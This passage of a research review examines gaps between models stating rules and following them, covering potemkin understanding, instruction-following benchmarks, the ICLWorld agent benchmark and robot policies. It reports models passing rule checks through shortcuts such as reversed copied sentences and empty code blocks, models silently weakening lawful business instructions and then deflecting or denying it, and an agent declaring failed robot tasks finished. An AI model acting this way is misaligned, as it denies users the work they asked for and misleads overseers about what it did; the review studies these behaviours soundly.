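| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The model solved more problems when it reasoned more, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would solve. A long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to recover from a poor start or make a new mistake, and a probe that reads the activations before the reasoning begins cannot detect either. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high reasoning effort, so the activations still contained some information about which problems the model would solve.

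Simple features of the question can also predict success. On programming problems, a linear probe on the activations of the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91, but a method that only counted the words in the problem scored 0.86, so the activations added little predictive information beyond the wording.

Activations also held information about which problems people find hard. In one set of competition problems, the probes' predictions of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the real values, depending on the model. Their predictions of the model's own success rate had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are distinct.

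None of this tests whether the model understood the instruction, because every prompt asks for a solution, and a model may understand the request perfectly but be unable to find one. A predicted failure can mean that the problem is hard, whereas Heo and colleagues' direction concerns constraints that a model could often meet.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) comes closer to measuring comprehension. It tested world action models, which control robots, on instructions to handle particular objects. Probes read from the first camera image which object the instruction had specified. The basic model had an average probe score of 0.514 and carried out 11.1% of the instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions scored 0.659 and carried out 47.8%.

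Comparing only two models would reveal little about the relationship, because the training may have improved many things at once. The researchers therefore also compared 36 instructions within each model, running each one 20 times. Instructions with higher probe scores were more likely to succeed, even after adjusting for the model used. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about four times the odds of success. This correlation may not be causal, because an object that is easy to identify may also be easy to grasp.

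### Grid puzzles with the same operation

A model can also organise tasks sensibly and still perform them unreliably. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) compared organisation with performance using puzzles that have no written instructions. The model sees coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to new grids. Their program generated 100 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids.

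Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models tested, transformed 63.5% of the test grids correctly. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in 23.2%. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The model evidently had a reliable rule for some puzzles, but for many others it had a partial rule or applied its rule inconsistently. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since at least one model solved each of the ten grids in 68.9% of them.

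To study the model's internal organisation, Mondorf and colleagues took its vector at the end of the third example, when the examples were enough to infer the rule. They labelled each puzzle by the parts their program had built it from. In a puzzle that turns the objects inside a box green, the layout is a box with objects, the selector is "inside" and the action is recolouring. For each kind of label, they calculated how often the vectors of two puzzles that shared a label were closer together than those of two that did not, which would be 50% by chance.

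At the layer where actions were most distinct, the results were 73.4% for actions, 64.5% for concepts, 62.5% for layouts and 57.7% for selectors. The model therefore grouped the puzzles mainly by what happened to the objects. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis with visually similar puzzles. The result for actions fell only to 71.6%, compared with about 60% for a method that used only visual features.

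The weaker result for selectors may help explain the errors. A model that represents the change to green must also identify which objects to change. But the measure only compares distances between whole vectors, so it could miss selector information that has little effect on those distances.

The gap between organisation and accuracy is clearer in a second model, VARC, which has only 18 million parameters. The researchers trained it from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It learned a separate vector for each puzzle, and these vectors were grouped by action even more strongly, at 86.2%, but it transformed only 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, and it solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles.

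The two models' vectors arise in different ways, so their separation scores are not strictly comparable. Still, VARC's results show that a model can group tasks by the right operation without being able to carry them out. The researchers did not test whether changing the vectors changes the answers, and they describe the link between the vectors' organisation and the model's behaviour as correlational. They suggest shifting a puzzle's vector towards another group, such as recolouring, and checking whether the model then recolours the objects.

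## Stating a rule correctly and then breaking it

Probes and interventions compare a model's activations with its behaviour. A tester who cannot see the activations can instead compare how the model explains a rule with how it applies it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme clearly and correctly, but when it had to write text in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it answered correctly that the words did not rhyme.

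Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams written for people, which developers often use to compare models, are unreliable tests of any model that can fail in this way.

### Why a short exam can be enough for a person

An exam includes only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the mistake with a question or two.

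Their formal version starts with all the strings that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string x as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. H is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions for which the following is true:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

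A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f*. Suppose, for simplicity, that people only ever hold the first two of these interpretations:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Poem with lines of 5, 7, 5 | Poem with lines of 5, 8, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 5 (correct) | valid | invalid |
| 5, 8, 5 | invalid | valid |
| Any three lines | valid | valid |

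The poem in the middle column is then enough to test a person's understanding, because only people with the correct interpretation accept it. But a model that accepts any three lines would also pass without knowing what a haiku is.

Mancoridis and colleagues show that such an exam is valid for models if models can hold the same interpretations as people, but this condition is stricter than necessary. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, and it would still fail the one-question exam if it rejected the first poem. Such misunderstandings therefore invalidate an exam only if a model can have them and still pass.

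The argument also assumes that every answer follows from an interpretation, which leaves no room for slips. In Duncan and colleagues' experiment on goal neglect, people sometimes broke rules that they could state both before and after the task. By the argument's logic, these people understood the rules and should have applied them. Even for people, then, being able to state a rule doesn't guarantee following it, at least when they have to work fast.

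### Defining 32 concepts and using them

To measure how often potemkins occur, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. They asked seven models to define each concept, then set three tasks that required using it. In classification, the model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, it had to produce an example that met given conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. In editing, it had to change or complete an example, such as a haiku with a missing part.

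The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate covers only these cases:

potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers, for correctly defined concepts

For classification, the researchers doubled the result, because guessing would already be wrong half the time. A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than guessing. The average classification rate was 0.55, so the models got 27.5% of the examples wrong and 72.5% right. The table converts the classification rates back into plain errors:

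| Model | Classification, potemkin rate | Classification, wrong | Generation, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Average of all seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The models made fewer errors in classification than in the other two tasks, but the doubling makes it look like the hardest. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

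### Whether people would pass

Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They answered it with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the tasks to people. Their answer is convincing for the rhyme scheme but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify 40 posts from an internet forum and experts decided the right answers. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still disagree with an expert about whether an angry post is an example of it. Testing people can also overturn assumptions about what they would do. When Webson and colleagues gave people irrelevant instructions, most did the usual task anyway.

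Another objection is that giving one correct definition is too easy a test. The researchers ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass, then checked whether it got ten more right. The longer test brought only modest gains. But getting all ten right is a strict requirement. A model that classified 90% of examples correctly would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

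The researchers also tested whether the models' ideas of the concepts were stable but slightly wrong, or contradictory. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then classified its own text in a separate conversation. The score was again twice the share of disagreements. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average. GPT-4o did so in 32%.

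Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from incoherence as well as wrong ideas, but for some models incoherence can explain only a small part of them. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in 2% of cases but misclassified 23.5% of the examples it was given. It may have had a stable wrong idea of some concepts, or it may have disagreed with the people who wrote the labels. Its own examples may also have been easier to classify than the ones the researchers supplied.

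A final test needed no human labels. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to grade answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The potemkin rate was 0.62, so 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. The researchers call this rate a lower bound, because a model can also fail to detect its own mistakes.

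The self-grading score is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every wrong grade comes from a misunderstood concept. In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. Claude may have known what a third cousin is and miscounted the generations. The two automatic tests also rank the models very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 on incoherence and 0.66 on self-grading, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 and 0.46, so the tests do not seem to measure the same weakness.

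### Rules that a program can check

Judging a poem or a definition takes an expert. Many tests of output correctness therefore use rules that a program can check without a human or AI judge, such as a limit on length or a ban on capital letters. IFEval, the test that Heo and colleagues used, introduced this approach in 2023 with 25 types of rule. The program checks only whether the response obeys the rule, so an essay that was required to have three paragraphs could get full marks even if every statement in it were false.

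IFEval's small number of rule types created another problem. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that IFBench (2025) showed models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types, doing better on those than on rules they had not seen. IFBench uses unseen rules, so it tests the same ability out of distribution.

To find out whether a model got the content or the rule wrong, a test has to score both. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, did this with multiple-choice questions and a small instruction about how to give the answer. Suppose the correct option is 12, a wrong option is 15 and the instruction says to add one to the correct answer:

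| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
| 13 | Correct |
| 12 | Instruction error |
| 16 | Knowledge error |
| 15 | Both |

A program could classify about 80% of the errors in this way. GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly when it only had to give the letter of the right option, and lost 29 points on average when it had to change the answer. Models also did worse when the instruction didn't affect the answer, for example when it applied only to numbers and the answer was a word.

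Murthy and colleagues suggest that the unclassified errors are probably severe failures to follow the instruction. Some may instead come from trouble with spelling. Qwen2.5 14B lost 60 points on instructions to change the answer's letters, such as by reversing them, but only 21 on instructions to add one to a number. Language models process words as tokens rather than letters, so a model could understand "backwards" and still misspell the result.

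Current models still break added rules in more practical work. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on tasks that a reference model could solve, with added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent's only error was breaking one of these instructions. The most common violations concerned the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and procedures such as avoiding unnecessary tool use. A test that scored only the result of the task would have counted these attempts as successes.

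### Many rules in one answer

IFEval prompts usually contain no more than three rules. Vasileva wrote prompts with up to twelve, drawn from 36 types, and gave them to 15 models. One prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e". The essay must have three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

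Vasileva scored each response in three ways. The partial score gives credit for near misses, so a text of 48 words gets about 0.96 when the rule requires 50. The single-rule rate is the share of rules that the response satisfies exactly. The strict rate counts a response only if it satisfies all its rules. A response that satisfies three of its four rules scores 75% on the single-rule rate and zero on the strict rate.

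The average single-rule rate fell slowly and predictably as the number of rules, k, increased:

single-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

For eight rules, the formula gives 40.8%, almost exactly the observed 40.7%. But only 5.7% of the responses satisfied all eight rules. The results for six of the models show how far the three scores can diverge:

| Model | Partial score | Single-rule rate | Strict rate | Rules at which strict success falls below 50% |
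|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 80.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8 | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.1 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.6 | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.3 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Vasileva explains why the strict rate collapses by multiplication. If a model has a 90% chance of satisfying each of eight rules, and the failures are independent, it satisfies all of them only 43% of the time. Failures on different rules were only weakly correlated, with an average coefficient of 0.067. On this account, the rules do not interfere with each other, whereas in Duncan's experiments, extra rules made people more likely to neglect a given one. But the single-rule rate also fell as Vasileva added rules, so a longer list did make each rule harder to satisfy.

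The assumption of independence also fits some models better than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same single-rule and strict rates, which suggests that when it failed, it usually failed most of the rules together. It probably ran out of tokens, because models that reason at length can reach the token limit before they finish the answer. With a higher limit, DeepSeek's strict rate first fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second place when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The test therefore partly measured whether these models had enough tokens to write an answer.

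### Copied sentences and empty code

A strict program can also pass a response that avoids the difficulty the rule was meant to create. One rule requires the sentences' word counts to form a palindrome, such as six, nine, six. A writer who uses new sentences has to count the words in each. Some models instead repeated their earlier sentences in reverse order, so the counts matched automatically.

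This copying produced 19.4% of all passes on the palindrome rule. It accounted for 83.3% of the passes by Llama 3.1 405B, but at most 8% of those by the Claude models. Another rule required code blocks, and the blocks were empty in 82.4% of the passes.

Vasileva calls these responses mechanical shortcuts. The copied text satisfies the rule as written, and finding such a solution may even require a good grasp of the rule. But passing this way does not show that the model can plan and count the lengths of new sentences. A model that tries to do this and misses by one word comes closer to what the rule was meant to test, yet the program scores it below a model that copies. Vasileva reports that all four loopholes she found would be easy to close.

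### Five causes of a wrong output

When a response is marked as breaking a rule, the score alone does not show why. The model may not have understood the rule, may have lost track of it during a long answer, or may lack a skill the rule requires. Its training may also favour a different response from the one requested, or the checker may be too strict.

If the model did not understand the rule, its errors should fit some other rule, as Qwen 1.5 14B's answers did in the n-back test. A separate comprehension question can help confirm this. Vasileva proposes using the difference between the partial score and the single-rule rate to measure rules that a model understands but fails to maintain. For the rule against repeating words, models had a partial score of 78.6 but a single-rule rate of 28.4%.

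However, the partial score is doubtful evidence of comprehension. Ordinary prose repeats some words but not all, so a model that was not given the rule could still get partial credit. The difference was close to zero for rules that are hard to follow partially, such as including a given word. Scoring texts that models wrote without being given the rule would show how much of the partial score is due to following it.

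If a model follows a rule and then loses it, its errors should start partway through the task. In the n-back test, Gemma 2 27B began with the right rule and drifted to another. Vasileva looked for a similar pattern in texts that had to avoid a particular letter, but in 70.6% of the genuine failures the first forbidden letter appeared in the first fifth of the text. In most of these failures, the model had evidently not followed the rule for long before breaking it.

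If a model lacks a skill, it should fail even when given only one rule. With a single rule, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time but correctly stated the number of words in their own text only 22% of the time. Chance errors, by contrast, should often disappear on a second try. Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer passed. The gain was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, so a model that failed a prompt once often failed it again. Asking models to plan before they wrote did not consistently help, which is further evidence that disorganised writing was not the main problem.

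Even a program that applies a rule perfectly can give a misleading score. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures to avoid a letter:

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempted the task and used the letter | 4,022 | 76.4% |
| It declined, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 | 18.8% |
| It used the letter while restating the rule | 210 | 4.0% |
| The checker mishandled capital letters | 46 | 0.9% |

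A model that begins "Here is a text without the letter k" states the rule correctly and breaks it in the same sentence by using the letter k. About 90% of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals instead. These counted as failures because the models had not produced the text, but the models had not lost track of the rule partway through a sentence.

Internal predictors of compliance, such as the direction Heo and colleagues found, could support these behavioural checks, but they would not show whether a model is unable to follow a rule or its training leads it to override the rule.

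### Silent overrides

Overrides are the hardest cause to identify, because the model may have understood the rule and been able to follow it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clearly worded business tasks, such as drafting agreed payment terms or writing a staff policy. He counted a response as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instruction without pointing out the change. AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, the market the test covers.

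| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The percentages for the two Claude models include all the scheduled tasks. With incomplete runs left out, they rise to 46.3% and 35.8%.

A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the overrides, because they were more common in sensitive fields. The two Claude models overrode 70.8% of the legal orders, 66.7% of those on sensitive staff matters and 65.4% of those in healthcare and in finance, far above their average of 36.2%. The other models were also more likely to override legal orders, at 19.9%. A model that could not draft documents to order should have had trouble in less sensitive fields too. It seems more likely that training had made the models cautious about legal, medical or financial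 harm, and this caution outweighed the order.

AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns of conversation. The model admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases, and in 20.0% it deflected the question, denied the change or kept its added warnings. The admissions are weaker evidence of the cause than they appear, because a model may agree with a persistent accusation to satisfy the user, and because by then it can compare the order with its draft. AlShikh could have asked each model to restate the order before it began, as some tests of agents do. A correct restatement followed by an altered draft would be better evidence that the model had understood the order and departed from it.

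*Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested another kind of conflict by instructing five small and medium-sized models to adopt two opposing personas, with no rule about which took priority. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked directly, but during the task they often favoured one persona without mentioning the other. Their silence therefore does not show that they were unable to detect the conflict. An AI judge classified the responses and may have misjudged some of the subtler compromises.

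### "Comprehension without competence"

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) proposes one explanation for many cases in which models state a rule correctly and then break it. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Both models correctly explained how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right.

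When a model explains a rule correctly but then answers wrongly, Zhang says that it comprehends the rule but lacks competence, while Mancoridis and colleagues say that it only appears to understand. They disagree mostly about words, since neither definition depends on what the model represented while it answered.

Zhang's explanation makes three empirical claims. The first is that a model's vector for a symbol averages over its uses, so "9.11" retains traces of dates and version numbers as well as decimals. The second is that the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that transform a vector after attention has gathered information, can only approximate exact operations. The third is that training to predict the next token gives a model no mechanism for turning an instruction into the corresponding procedure. Zhang concludes that the gap will persist in larger models and other model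 families unless the architecture changes.

The decimal example supports only the first part. Version numbers plausibly interfered with the comparison. But when Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method, it worked through the same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. The architecture therefore did not prevent the model from making the comparison, and whether it did so depended on the form of the request.

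The claim about approximation also leaves room for exact answers, because a model has to choose one token from a fixed list, and an internal value close to 8 may be enough to make it write "8". Zhang also cites a proof that transformers can solve more kinds of problems if they write intermediate steps, but regards these as a way around the limit. But in a test of whether a model can carry out an instruction, written steps are a legitimate method, just as they are for a person doing long multiplication.

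The claim that instructions and execution are not connected conflicts with the experiments on activations. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues moved the vectors of a written instruction into another prompt, the model ranked the right answer higher. Zhang's evidence for separate pathways includes maps of the model's vectors made with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. Even an accurate map could show only that descriptions and calculations lie in different places. Showing that no information passes between them would require a causal intervention.

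Models with broadly the same architecture also differ in ways that an architectural limit can't easily explain. In the tests by Farajidizaji and Raina, the smallest Qwen3.5 model mostly ignored the instruction to choose a wrong option in reading questions, while the largest almost always followed it. Zhang acknowledges that the study covers models without tools or extended reasoning, and that its extension to reasoning models is untested. The evidence supports a gap between explaining a rule and following it in particular models under particular prompts. The size of that gap evidently depends on training, scale and how much room a model has to work through the task.

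## ICLWorld: comprehension, transfer and success measured on the same agents

Few of the studies so far tested comprehension, transfer and output correctness on the same model. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on six recent models working as agents. The benchmark, released from Tsinghua University in November 2026, has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. In each task the agent gets a goal and a rule for reaching it. The rule is given either as text or as a video of a person applying it without stating it. The researchers built the applications and recorded the 630 videos themselves, and they made many of the rules arbitrary, so that an agent could not remember a task from its training or work out the rule from common sense.

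### One message, three rules

Every task has three versions, which share the goal and the starting situation but have different rules. In one of them, the agent has to rewrite draft notifications for three customers and send them back. Suppose a draft reads "your order has shipped":

| Version | Rule | Correct message |
|---|---|---|
| A | First letter small, all the others capital | yOUR ORDER HAS SHIPPED |
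| B | First letter capital, all the others small | Your order has shipped |
| C | Every word starts with a capital | Your Order Has Shipped |

An agent that tidied up messages in the usual way, whatever rule it had received, would succeed under version B and fail under the other two. A tester who used only version B could not tell whether the agent was following the rule or its habit. The input matters too, because the one-word draft "hello" would have the same correct answer under B and C.

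### How the benchmark measures each ability

To measure comprehension, Liu and colleagues let the agent study the rule and then, before its first action, asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation. The main branch continued without the question or the answer, so the question could not influence the run. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, by contrast, asking models for a prediction changed what some of them did next.

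Transfer has three levels. The first puts the agent in exactly the situation shown in the video. The second gives it a new instance in the same application, such as different songs in a music library. The third moves the task to another application with a different layout, or to a robot setup with a different arm, table and friction.

To measure output correctness, a program checks the final state, such as the messages sent or the positions of the blocks. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal and satisfies every part of the rule. Failed runs can still earn partial credit. In a control condition, the agent receives the goal without any rule.

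The agents used the same kind of graphical interface throughout. They clicked and typed on the computer tasks, and on the robot tasks they looked at three camera views and pressed buttons that moved or turned an arm by a chosen amount.

### Results

The main experiment used version C of every task, almost always with new instances. These are the percentages of tasks that each model completed:

| Model | Computer, text | Computer, video | Robot, text | Robot, video |
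|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 | 77.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

To compare comprehension with task completion, Liu and colleagues ran three of the models on 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks, in all three versions and with video rules. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the computer questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and completed 19.6% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and completed 5.9% of the runs.

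GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6% of the computer tasks under version A, 48.6% under B and 75.7% under C, but only 37.8% under all three. Liu and colleagues point out that this is half its rate under a single rule. They are comparing it with version C, the model's easiest, and it is about two-thirds of the model's average of 57.7%. Some drop is also inevitable when a task counts only if all three runs succeed. If the model's successes under the three rules had been unrelated, it would have solved only about 18% of the tasks under all three, so it was evidently reliable on some tasks and not on others.

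Without a rule, the three models completed between 2.7% and 8.1% of the computer tasks, or six runs in total. Three of these runs were on the same task, merging conflicting records. A file in the workspace listed when each field had last changed, and all three models kept the newer values, as the rule happened to require. In another run, the model opened the first safe cell it came to on each Minesweeper board, which matched the missing rule of choosing the cell nearest the upper-left corner. The no-rule control therefore works well for the computer tasks. It is less informative for the robot tasks, where no model succeeded without the rule, because the same models completed at most five of the 17 under any version of the rule.

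The models differed more in transfer. Thirteen easy computer tasks allowed a direct comparison between the situation in the video and a new one. The four weaker models succeeded in 84.6% of runs in the same situation and 46.2% in the new one. With text rules, their success hardly changed (57.7% and 53.8%), so the new situations were not much harder in themselves. These models had probably repeated many of the actions in the video without extracting the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 100% to 92.3%, a difference of one task, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 100% to 84.6%, a difference of two.

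Moving to a different application made little difference to the two strongest models. The weaker ones often improved, and Kimi K3 rose from 16.2% to 35.1% with video rules. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the replacement applications were easier to navigate. Success at this level therefore depends on the design of the new application as well as on transfer.

### Recognising a rule and operating an arm

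Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents usually know the rule but fail to carry it out. This looks much like potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. But agents answering the comprehension question only have to recognise the rule among several options, which is easier than stating it. One robot task is to load four coloured blocks into a box in a set order. The order is red, yellow, blue, green in version A; red, green, blue, yellow in version B; and green, blue, yellow, red in version C. If the options were these three orders, an agent that had noticed only that the first block was green could pick the right one without knowing enough to load the box.

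The scores are also so close to 100% that they barely distinguish strong agents from weak ones. A stricter test would require the agent to state the rule in its own words or predict the correct final state for a new instance. Testers could also give the questions to agents that had not seen the rule, to find out how many can be answered from the options alone.

The form of the rule also affected success. In the main experiment, the four weaker models' success rate on computer tasks was 6.1 percentage points higher when the rule was given as text than as video, although the clicking and typing were the same. Averaged over all the models, the gap was widest (9.6 points) for rules about which procedure to follow, which often can't be inferred from the final result. Some of the failures with video must therefore have happened because the models didn't fully understand the rule.

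Failures on the robot tasks are weaker evidence about understanding. In one run of the block-loading task, GPT-6 Astra answered the rule question correctly, picked the right first block and lowered it into the box. The block did not settle into place, and after trying several times to grasp it again, the agent reported that it could not correct the position and gave up. In the main experiment, only 14.9% of GPT-6 Astra's failed robot runs earned any partial credit. In the rest, the arm did not reach even the first milestone, so the final state contained almost no evidence of which rule the agent was trying to follow.

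GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it detected its execution had fallen short. Claude Opus 5.5 instead declared the task finished in 56% of its failures. It may have misread the camera images, or it may have been working toward the wrong result.

The computer runs are better evidence, because operating an application is much easier for these agents than operating an arm, and the workflow is the same in all three versions of a task. GPT-6 Astra solved 28 of the 37 tasks under version C but only 14 under all three, so on at least 14 tasks it could operate the application well enough and still failed under another rule. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because each version was run only once, but the rest must have to do with the rules.

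In the number-sliding game 2048, models did far better with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles, which are common aims of the game, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labelling programming problems by difficulty, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. An agent may therefore know an unusual rule but return to a familiar aim while it works. Some rules also take more work to apply. Another Minesweeper version requires the agent to compare the sums of the numbers around each safe cell, which is harder than finding the cell nearest a corner.

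### Answers from a side branch

A correct answer in the side branch shows that the agent could retrieve the rule when asked, but not that it used the rule during the run. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where gpt-oss-20b, an open model, had to navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They asked the model about its surroundings in a separate pass and excluded the answers from their main analysis, because a question may bring out information that the model had not used in its decision.

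The researchers picked out three decisions in which the model had walked into a wall, and in all three it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three hand-picked cases can show that such a gap exists but not how common it is. In a larger analysis, the researchers tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of six answers about the current state changed in only 14 of these cases, so the questions mostly did not capture whatever changed the preference.

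The written reasoning was much more strongly connected to the action. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the start of the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 60% to 67%, and its own original move only 13% to 17%. For an agent that reasons in writing, a tester could therefore check whether the rule appears in the reasoning just before the action that depends on it. The tester could also paste the agent's own correct answer back into the run. If success rose, the agent had known the rule but had not recalled it when needed. If success did not change, the agent more likely had trouble carrying out the rule.

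### Reaching for the wrong fruit

ICLWorld treats its agents as black boxes. Several other studies from 2026 looked inside robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Researchers can read and change these policies' activations, but the policies are smaller and more specialised than the agents in ICLWorld, so the results may not apply to a general model that moves an arm by pressing buttons.

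*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple behavioural test of π0.5, a robot policy that other researchers had trained further on simulated table-top tasks. In one task, the instruction names a fruit to put on a plate. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the name, for example from pear to peach, without changing the scene. In all ten episodes, the arm still reached for the original fruit.

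The policy might have learned to prefer pears or to reach for a particular place. To find out which, the researchers kept the instruction the same and swapped the named fruit with another. The policy grasped the right fruit in three of 18 episodes and went to the named fruit's old location in the other 15, so in this scene it had evidently memorised where to reach. Both samples are small, but the results are unlikely to be due to chance, especially the first.

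Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same behaviour in four policies, including π0.5. With the usual instructions, the policies completed at least 98% of simulated tasks with household objects. When the instruction named another object within reach, they still went to the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, the figures were 80.8% and 94.2% for the two policies tested. The training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the camera image alone. This failure is the reverse of the block that would not settle, because the arm works well but goes to the wrong object. A check of the final state would score both runs as zero.

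The policies used language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success of π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the household objects and from 98.0% to 11.7% on another set of tasks. Probes on two of the policies also identified the newly named object almost perfectly. But these probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, which include the object's name, so they could have identified a peach from the word "peach" alone, even if the model had not connected the word with anything in the image.

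### Telling missing meaning from failed transfer into action

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tried to close this loophole. They too kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction. In some tests they replaced the object's name. In others they removed it and described the target by its position, as in "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", so that nobody could identify it without the image. They then compared the movements that the policy put out for the two instructions:

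D = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖

Here a and a′ are the two movements, each a list of seven numbers, and σ is the usual spread of each number. The policy counts as having responded if D is larger than in 95% of cases where the researchers reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. About 5% of those rewordings would also count as responses.

A separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the new target in 100% of the name changes and 95.8% of the position descriptions, so the instructions were clear enough for a capable model. The robot policy, OpenVLA, responded to 6.8% of the name changes and 7.7% of the position descriptions, hardly more often than it responded to a change of wording. Another policy, Octo, responded to 42.7% and 37.5%, so the gap varies widely between policies.

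In many scenes the two objects lay in roughly the same direction, which could have hidden a response. But the result was no different for the 44 of the 600 name changes where the directions were more than 45 degrees apart. OpenVLA responded to 4.5% of these.

Jin and colleagues also sorted the 600 position descriptions by whether Qwen2.5-VL had found the target and whether the arm's first movement pointed towards it:

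| Target found | First movement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Towards the target | 51.8% |
| Yes | Towards the other object, or unclear | 44.0% |
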